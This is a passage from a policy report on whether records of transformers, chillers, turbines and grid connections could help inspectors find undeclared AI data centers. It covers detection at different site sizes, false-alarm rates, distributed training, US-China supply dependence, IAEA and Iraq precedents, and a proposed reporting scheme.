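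A 10 MW site's equipment is much more ordinary. The site might need one transformer of about 12 MVA and ten 1 MW air-cooled chillers. If it made its own power, it might need four or five piston engines. It often wouldn't need a transmission line, so it could do without a large power transformer. A 1 MW site could run on the kind of transformer found outside shopping centers, with a chiller or two on the roof. Below about 10 MW, a site no longer needs the equipment that is easiest to trace.

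### How often a warning would be right

Even a good method of picking out suspicious orders can produce mostly false alarms if hidden sites are rare. In an invented example, inspectors have 1,000 equipment orders, 5 of which serve a hidden site. Their check flags 90% of the hidden site's orders and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag about 54 orders on average, of which about 50 would be false alarms.

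The check flags 4.5 of the 5 orders on average. It also flags about 50 of the 995 ordinary ones, so only 8% of its flags are correct. That error rate might be acceptable if inspectors can make 54 visits, but a flag alone would be poor grounds for accusing a government.

Suppose they then run a second check on the flagged orders, with the same error rates as the first but independent errors. Both checks would flag about 4 of the hidden site's orders and 2.5 ordinary ones, so 62% of the remaining flags would be correct.

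| Orders still under suspicion | For the hidden site | Ordinary | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 5 | 995 | None flagged yet |
| After one check | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| After a second, independent check | 4 | 2.5 | 62% |
| After a second, linked check | 4 | 25 | 14% |

Each independent check that flags an order multiplies the odds that it belongs to the hidden site by 18 (90% divided by 5%). The odds start at 1 to 199, rise to about 1 to 11 after one flag, and reach about 1.6 to 1 after two. But requiring both flags finds only 81% of the hidden site's orders, compared with 90% for one check.

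The last row assumes that the checks tend to make the same mistakes. If the first check wrongly flags an ordinary order, the second has a 50% chance of flagging it too. About 25 ordinary orders then remain flagged, and only 14% of flags are correct.

Equipment records are often linked in this way. A new steelworks needs a large transformer, switchgear and a grid connection because it uses a lot of power. An inspector who finds all three records learns little more than from the transformer order alone. The other two may help confirm the address, but they don't make a data center much more likely.

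Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and power monitoring as independent, since a building that looks normal from above may still draw an unusual amount of power. That is a good reason to use both, as each might catch what the other misses. Their false alarms are less independent. A refrigerated warehouse has a lot of outdoor cooling and draws steady power, so it could trigger both.

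A better second check would be to find out what the electricity is used for. If a building uses 50 MW but receives no raw materials and ships no products, it probably isn't a factory. Information about the tenant, deliveries or staff is more likely than another record of electrical equipment to distinguish a data center from a steelworks.

Small sites are much harder to find because there are many more ordinary customers of similar size. Suppose one hidden site is among 100,000 such customers. Two independent checks with the same error rates as before would leave about 250 false alarms, and fewer than 1 flag in 300 would be correct. Inspectors would need much more accurate checks or many more visits.

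### Detection at four sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten assessed how well several methods could find sites of four sizes, which correspond to 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 MW at their figure of 1 kW per H100-equivalent. The table summarizes their judgments about sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | What inspectors need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Works | Works | Hard to tell from other buildings | Fails | No permission |
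| Aircraft and drones | Works | Works | More detail, but a similar problem | Fails | Access to airspace |
| Power monitoring | Works | Shows the load, but not its purpose | Blends in with hospitals and cold stores | Fails | Help from the utility |
| Documents, informants and staff | Many leads | Fewer leads | Few leads | Very few leads | Varies |

They conclude that most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are still detectable, but detection gets much harder below that size. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a short summary of their paper, turns this into a rule of thumb: governments could enforce a pause as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents and nobody is actively hiding sites.

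Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a violator could conceal even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents well enough to escape detection, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Unusual designs may also increase a violator's risk of being detected. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) find in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that such sites can depend on specialized suppliers, which are fewer and easier to trace.

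The 10,000 figure also rests on a single analysis, Clymer's test of his satellite image classifier. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, but the assessment leaves out consumer graphics chips, which a violator might also use.

A site's power draw determines how much cooling and electrical equipment it needs, so the size at which it stands out is closer to 10 MW than to 10,000 H100-equivalents. On Epoch AI's measure, which uses 8-bit speed, one Rubin chip counts as almost nine H100s. A 10 MW site could hold 4,000 Rubin chips, or about 35,000 H100-equivalents, but only 5,000 to 6,000 H100s. The rule of thumb therefore overstates how easy it is to detect a site with the newest chips, and understates it for a site with old or inefficient ones.

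Equipment evidence is strong above about 100 MW, where orders are unusual and inspectors could visit nearly every candidate site. Between 10 and 100 MW, it can narrow a search if inspectors can connect orders to addresses and have some independent evidence of what each building does. Below 10 MW, it can help confirm a tip but is unlikely to provide the first lead.

This makes equipment a poor way to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations, since a violator could break either with a site of 6 MW or less. It is much better suited to a limit of 10²⁷, because a 10 MW site full of Rubin chips would need between 14 months and five years to perform that many operations, depending on the arithmetic it used. Equipment could also help to enforce Aguirre's ban on clusters that perform 10²⁰ operations per second, each of which would need about 60 MW of Rubin chips using 16-bit arithmetic.

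### Splitting a project over several sites

Distributed training could let a violator avoid building a large site. Performing 10²⁷ operations in 100 days on Rubin chips, using 16-bit arithmetic, takes about 180 MW. Twenty 9 MW sites could share that load, and none would need the kind of equipment that stands out. Scher and Thiergart expect that a violator would probably try something like this, and they give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could contribute to a large run. With H100s, such a site would need 9 or 10 MW.

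Splitting also gives inspectors more chances. If they find each site independently with probability *p*, their chance of finding at least one of *n* sites is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each of ten sites has a 20% chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one is 89%. If each has a 5% chance, it is 40%. These percentages are also invented, but they show that a violator gains from splitting only if each small site is much harder to find than the large one.

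In practice, splitting a project into ten 9 MW sites probably does help hide it. Smaller sites have many more ordinary buildings to blend in with. The chances of detecting each site may also not be independent, because inspectors who fail to recognize one could miss nine others of the same design. Finding one site might not expose the whole project, since a 9 MW site could look like a minor violation. But repeated designs could also help inspectors, because the suppliers of a discovered site may have records of similar orders for the others.

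Barnett also suggests that governments could limit the total memory of the chips at an unmonitored site, lower the size at which monitoring begins, or ask internet companies to look for the data that sites exchange during training. He expects a skilled violator might be able to disguise that traffic. Lowering the size threshold would bring many more buildings under monitoring, and equipment records would be least useful for finding these smaller sites.

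If distributed training works well, the size of the smallest useful site matters more to inspectors than the size of the whole project. Equipment records could miss even a project of several hundred megawatts if it were split among small sites. Barnett's plan would therefore restrict research on distributed training as well as on algorithms. These restrictions would also keep violators dependent on sites large enough to need traceable equipment.

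## Who controls the supply, and whether states would share the records

Even when a hidden site is large enough to need traceable equipment, inspectors have to obtain the records. Manufacturers, grid companies and customs authorities have most of them, and a government can usually decide whether foreigners may see its country's files. Access would probably be hardest in China, which makes nearly all of its own equipment.

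### Makers and buyers

| Country or region | Main equipment it makes | What it mainly buys abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Gas turbines, chillers, some transformers | Most of its large transformers, many of its batteries |
| China | Transformers, switchgear, batteries, chillers, core steel, less advanced gas turbines | The most advanced gas turbines and parts for them |
| Europe | Transformers, switchgear, gas turbines | Batteries, some core steel |
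| Japan | Gas turbines, transformers, core steel, chillers | Battery materials, natural gas |
| South Korea | Transformers, core steel, batteries, some gas turbines | Battery materials, natural gas |

Foreign factories have records of about four in five of the large transformers that Americans buy. Mexican records would be especially useful, because the United States buys about 95% of Mexico's transformer exports, according to the Climate Leadership Council. Hardly any foreign companies have records of transformers in China.

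If a scheme covered only exports, inspectors could learn a lot about American sites and very little about Chinese ones. The United States would be unlikely to accept that, so the scheme would have to include domestic sales too.

### How much American data centers buy from China

Estimates of China's share of American transformer imports run from 3% to nearly 30%, largely because they count different things.

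| Source | Transformers | Switchgear | Lithium-ion batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rystad Energy, by value, year to June 2026 | 3% | Under 1% of breakers | 50% |
| Coalition for a Prosperous America, 2025 | 10% | No figure | 59% |
| Bloomberg, as Digital Watch reports | Near 30% in some categories | Near 30% in some categories | Over 40% |

The lowest figures come from Rystad Energy's *US executive order targets Chinese grid hardware* (2026). The Coalition for Prosperous America's *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* finds that China's direct share of transformer imports has fallen from 27% to 10%. The coalition, which campaigns for American manufacturers, thinks part of the fall only reflects how imports are recorded, since China also exports through countries such as Vietnam.

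The highest figures are from Bloomberg's 2026 reporting, summarized in Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment*. Bloomberg also cited Wood Mackenzie data showing that American imports of Chinese "high-power" transformers rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025.

Most of those 8,000 were probably much smaller than the transformers at a large AI site. The coalition values all American imports of transformers, switchgear and lithium-ion batteries in 2025 at $77.1 billion. Even if all of that had been spent on transformers, China's 10% would be $7.7 billion, or less than $1 million per transformer. A large power transformer typically costs several million dollars.

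None of these figures is for data centers alone, and data centers may depend on China more than other buyers do. According to 凤凰网, Wood Mackenzie analyst Ben Boucher told CNBC that the shortage is worst for transformers above 100 MVA, a size range in which data center developers have turned to Chinese manufacturers for faster delivery.

American dependence on China is much clearer for batteries. South Korea, the next largest supplier, provides only 15% of American lithium-ion imports, and Japan provides 13%. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026) puts China's share of production at 70 to 90% for a group of grid components that includes inverters, batteries and control systems.

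In August 2026, President Trump signed an order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure* (White House, 2026), that lets the energy secretary block purchases of foreign-made grid equipment. It covers transformers, breakers, turbines and batteries, including the backup batteries at some data centers. The order gives the growth of AI and data centers as one reason a supply disruption would now do more damage (Federal Register, 2026).

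The detailed rules are due by December 24. Rystad expects them to affect batteries most, because American buyers have already moved away from Chinese transformers and breakers. If the rules also cover factories in South Korea or Mexico that use Chinese parts or money, they could make several kinds of equipment scarcer at once.

### What China still buys abroad

China's main gap is in advanced gas turbines. Foreign manufacturers licensed turbine designs to Chinese companies in the 2000s but withheld the design of the hottest blades and continued to supply many of those parts.

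Jet engines have similar parts, and the United States has already used them as leverage. In late May 2025, it suspended some sales of engine technology to the Chinese aircraft maker COMAC in response to China's limits on critical mineral exports. It lifted the suspension in early July, after the two governments reached a truce.

Cutting off turbine parts would do little to stop a Chinese data center, though. Gas plants produce only about 3% of China's electricity, and a site can draw on coal, hydroelectric, nuclear, wind or solar power through the grid. China used about 10 trillion kWh in 2025, or more than 1,100 GW on average, so a 100 MW site would add less than 0.01% to the country's electricity use.

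### What each side could cut off

A Western coalition has far more control over China's chips than over its grid equipment. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, is still the best that China can buy with a license. On November 16, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again, including those for foreign data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. If the coalition stopped selling transformers to China, Chinese manufacturers could supply nearly all the transformers the country needed.

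China could slow American construction, mainly by withholding batteries and materials. It did something similar in 2025, when it restricted exports of rare-earth magnets. Shipments to the United States then fell sharply, and some American production lines stopped. China had made 94% of the world's permanent magnets in 2024.

In October 2025, China announced rules, since paused, that would also have covered some foreign products containing rare earths processed in China. The Climate Leadership Council worries that China could do the same with transformer materials. A Korean transformer with a core of Chinese steel might then need Beijing's permission to be shipped to Texas.

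China probably couldn't stop American data centers from opening. It supplies few of their largest transformers, at least directly, and operators could use lead-acid batteries, an older type, for backup. These would take up more room and need replacing sooner, but a company about to spend billions on chips would accept that.

This imbalance matters most for verification if chipmaking spreads. Today, the governments that host TSMC and the memory manufacturers can learn a good deal about China's chip supply without asking Beijing. If China made enough of its own accelerators, those governments would lose that information, and equipment records couldn't replace it without China's cooperation.

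### Does mutual dependence help?

Dependence on each other has helped the United States and China reach truces. In October 2025, the United States delayed some new export controls on chipmaking equipment and other technology, and China delayed its rare-earth controls by a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump and Xi Turn Back Clock While China Flexes Its Muscles*. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* argues that the two countries' May 2026 summit also began to create institutions for managing their mutual vulnerabilities.

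But a government can use information about who depends on it to decide where to apply pressure. *Power Surge* (2025), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that companies in North America, Europe and Asia faced demands for sensitive data when they applied for Chinese mineral export licenses in 2025. A company that reveals which factory uses a particular magnet also reveals which factory would stop without it. The same goes for a list of American substations that need Chinese spare parts.

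Each country is also trying to depend less on the other. As the August order takes effect, Chinese companies should sell less equipment to American sites and so have fewer records of those sites. Mutual dependence seems more likely to lead the two governments to negotiate than to share equipment records. So far, it has led them to postpone restrictions but not to exchange any records.

Governments would have less to fear from a reporting scheme that nobody could use to refuse a sale. The seller would deliver the transformer as usual and file a report, and member governments would promise not to use the reports for export controls. Because they might break that promise, it would help if an international body kept the reports instead of national trade ministries.

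### Annex II of the IAEA's Additional Protocol

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, already collects reports of this kind. Iraq hid much of its nuclear program from the agency's inspectors until 1991. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to help it find undeclared activities, and about 140 countries now have an agreement based on it in force.

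Annex II of the protocol lists equipment and materials made for nuclear work, such as reactor vessels, fuel-handling machines and centrifuge parts. The European version, *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria*, requires countries to file quarterly reports giving "the identity, quantity, location of intended use in the receiving State" for each export. If the agency asks, the importing country must confirm the details within 60 days.

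Some materials on the list also have ordinary uses, so the annex requires reports only above a set quantity. The threshold for reactor-grade graphite is 30 tonnes exported to one country in 12 months, and the threshold for zirconium tubes is 500 kg. Adding up a year's shipments makes it harder to avoid a report by splitting an order.

Annex I requires a country to tell the agency where certain kinds of domestic manufacturing take place, such as making centrifuge rotors, and on what scale. An AI agreement would need a stronger version of this for China that requires a report on each domestic sale.

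The United States and China both have Additional Protocols, although China's mainly covers its nuclear trade and cooperation with countries that have no nuclear weapons. American companies use the forms in *AP-A through AP-Q various site forms*, which include one for exports and one for confirming imports. Both governments therefore have some experience reporting equipment to an international body.

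Outsiders can't easily judge how well Annex II works, because the agency keeps the reports confidential. There seems to be no public case in which an export report alone exposed a secret plant. One reason is that some exporting countries had no duty to report. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya, and the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan shipped them through Dubai. Malaysia had no Additional Protocol, so nobody there had to report the export. Intelligence agencies had the ship carrying the parts stopped in 2003.

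Annex II is also out of date, because the IAEA's board has not updated it to match the many revisions that exporting countries have made to their own nuclear control lists since 1997. An equipment list for AI would go out of date faster, especially for cooling, so the agreement's members would need a routine way to change the list.

### Import monitoring in Iraq

The plan for Iraq was broader because it covered equipment that factories also use for ordinary purposes, such as fermenters, chemical vessels and precision machine tools. It came from the Security Council's sanctions committee, the IAEA and UNSCOM, the commission dismantling Iraq's banned non-nuclear weapons. The United Nations circulated the plan in 1995, and the Security Council approved it in Resolution 1051 in March 1996.

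Exporting countries had to notify a joint unit of UNSCOM and the IAEA before they sold a listed item to Iraq. Iraq had to report the same purchase and say where it would use the item, and inspectors could then check that it was there. The UN resolution behind the scheme, as posted on the website of OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, also required countries to report any attempts they learned of to get around it. Transformer makers could similarly report orders they had turned down because the buyer wouldn't give an address.

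The scheme never had a fair test. Sanctions still blocked most of Iraq's trade, and UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that Iraq was already keeping inspectors out of some sites in June 1996. The inspectors left in December 1998 and didn't return for almost four years. In January 2003, the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, reported that Iraq had imported 380 rocket engines despite the sanctions.

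Iraq's attempt to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes shows how ambiguous a purchase can be. American officials said in 2002 that the tubes were for uranium centrifuges. IAEA inspectors visited factories and examined documents, and concluded in March 2003 that the tubes were probably for artillery rockets. American investigators later agreed. An order for a large transformer would likewise be a good reason to visit a site, though weak evidence of a violation.

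### The Iran procurement channel

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further and required permission for each sale. Any country that wanted to sell Iran an item on the international control lists for nuclear equipment or dual-use goods had to send the Security Council a proposal describing the item, its buyer, its purpose and where Iran would use it. A working group of the deal's parties normally had 20 working days to make a recommendation. For dual-use goods, the exporting country also had to secure the right to check how Iran used them.

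Only a few dozen proposals went through the Iran nuclear deal's procurement channel in its first several years, and most were approved. Some governments reported sales that had bypassed it. After the United States left the deal in 2018, many companies avoided even permitted trade for fear of American sanctions. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in 2025, which in practice ended the channel.

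An AI scheme could copy the channel's detailed forms without its approval step. A working group could review a few dozen nuclear sales, but reviewing thousands of transformers and chillers would delay hospitals and power stations. The channel also depended on a political deal that one large member could wreck by leaving, and a US-China scheme would have the same weakness.

### What a reporting scheme would need

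Sites start to stand out at around 10 MW, so a scheme could set its limits near that level. The table shows one possible version, in which each limit would apply to the total over 12 months, as in Annex II.

| Listed item | Size limit | Who files |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Any unit above 10 MVA | The manufacturer and the first owner, then the owner after each move or sale |
| Gas turbines, piston engines and fuel cells | 10 MW in total for one address | The manufacturer or dealer, the owner and the gas supplier |
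| Chillers, cooling towers and dry coolers | 10 MW of cooling for one address (about 2,850 tons) | The manufacturer or dealer, and the owner |
| Grid connections | 10 MW, including old connections with a new user | The grid company and the customer |

The 10 MVA limit for transformers matches the existing customs code. The August order instead leaves out distribution networks and transmission lines below 69 kV, according to Morgan Lewis' *Bulk-Power System Executive Order Adds a New Grid Supply Chain Compliance Layer* (2026). The order would cover the transformers at most 100 MW sites but miss those at many 10 MW sites.

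The table omits medium-voltage switchgear and batteries because they have too many other buyers, and because a site that uses enough of them to matter would almost always need something else in the table.

The scheme would also need a record of equipment already in place. Steptoe's *Executive Order 14420 National Emergency Declaration Imposes New Restrictions* says the order requires the energy secretary to identify risky foreign equipment on the American grid. This could be the start of an inventory, but it would cover Chinese equipment that might be open to sabotage, not everything large enough to supply a data center.

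A joint office, modeled on the one for Iraq, could compare sellers' reports with buyers' without reading most of them. The manufacturer and the first owner could each convert the same digital copy of a transformer's test report into a short code, called a cryptographic hash, that doesn't reveal the contents, and send the code to the office. If the office received a code from the manufacturer but no matching code from an owner, it would know that someone hadn't filed.

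The office could then ask the government to open that one record, and the code would show whether anyone had changed it since. Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed a similar system for nuclear weapons declarations in 2019.

Comparing the manufacturer's filing with the owner's works well for a German transformer exported to China, because the two companies answer to different governments. For a Chinese transformer in China, the government could tell both companies not to file, and the office would see no mismatch. Inspectors would need some other way to find out how many transformers a factory had made.

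Serial numbers could help. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians used the numbers on captured German tanks to estimate production. If a factory numbers its products in order, and inspectors see *k* of them, the highest being number *m*, then their estimate of the total is:

$$N \approx m + \frac{m}{k} - 1$$

An estimate based on serial numbers put German tank production for August 1942 at 327, while conventional intelligence put it at 1,550. German records later showed that the factories had built 342. If inspectors read 20 nameplates from one transformer factory's yearly series and the highest number was 380, they would estimate that the factory made about 398 transformers that year. If it had reported only 330, it would have to explain the difference. A careful violator could number secret units separately, so inspectors would also want to visit factories and check how much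 core steel they had used.

The office should first ask the government about a single unmatched report, since most will be clerical mistakes. It could ask for an inspection if the government didn't answer, if the equipment wasn't at its declared address, or if a separate source, such as a satellite image, suggested a data center there. The IAEA similarly lets a country explain an inconsistency, in normal cases, before it asks for access, and then gives at least 24 hours' notice. An operator might be able to remove some chips in that time, but not a 200-ton transformer or a field of chillers.

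### Objections from companies and grid operators

Equipment makers would worry about trade secrets. A competitor could learn a lot from a maker's customer list, and an AI company might not want rivals to know where it was building. Reports could leave out prices and designs, and the joint office could keep the rest confidential, as the IAEA does.

The IAEA also allows "managed access", in which a country limits what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets. At a suspected data center, inspectors could measure the incoming power and count racks without looking at any screens. They would only be trying to establish whether the building was an undeclared AI site, which wouldn't require seeing a model.

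A more serious objection from grid operators is that a complete map of large transformers would help anyone planning an attack. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. The next year, the Wall Street Journal reported that a federal analysis had found that losing nine important substations could black out most of the United States. A government would be reluctant to give its main rival a list of such substations.

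Publishing only regional totals would protect the grid, but inspectors couldn't use them to find a site. Sealed records are a better compromise, since the office would open only the few it had questions about. Most substations are already visible in satellite images. The images don't show which substations matter most, but the scheme wouldn't need to collect that information.

Ordinary buyers would object to the paperwork. American companies are already unhappy about the August order. Trabish (2026), in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, reports that they support its aim but think rules based on where equipment comes from, rather than what it can do, are misguided and threaten investment. A reporting scheme would avoid the objection about origin because it would treat all large transformers alike.

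The limits would exempt most hospitals, shops and offices. For buyers above the limits, one more form would add little to the cost of a transformer that already comes with a test report and a transport permit. Reporting can also help buyers. In the UN debate on Resolution 1051, a Security Council member argued that the scheme would serve Iraq's interests by encouraging others to trade with it. A data center developer with a clean record might similarly find it easier to buy equipment abroad.

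### Where US-China talks stand

The United States and China began regular talks on AI risks only in 2026, and they have not discussed equipment records in public. At a meeting on September 20, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the meeting.

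President Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later, and the two governments agreed to set up the channel and hold another round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also extended their trade truce by two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The channel is still mostly an intention. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Either side might one day use it to ask about an unexplained delivery of transformers, but the other would have no duty to answer.

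*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither commitment limits how much computing power a country may have, so there is nothing yet for equipment records to verify. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

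Agreeing on inspections would be much harder than agreeing on alerts. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over AI leaves even safety talks vulnerable to worries about access and verification. Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested, according to EconoTimes, that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. For equipment, that could mean publishing the total capacity of large transformers sold each year, which would reveal little about any one site.

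US and Chinese researchers are further along than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, examines how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that another country could check. It discusses verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. These methods vary in maturity, and the paper calls for more research and testing, including work on tools that both countries would trust.

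Equipment records would fit best under infrastructure. They could help check a claim such as "we have no undeclared data center above 10 MW", but both governments would first have to agree to make that claim and let someone compare the records.
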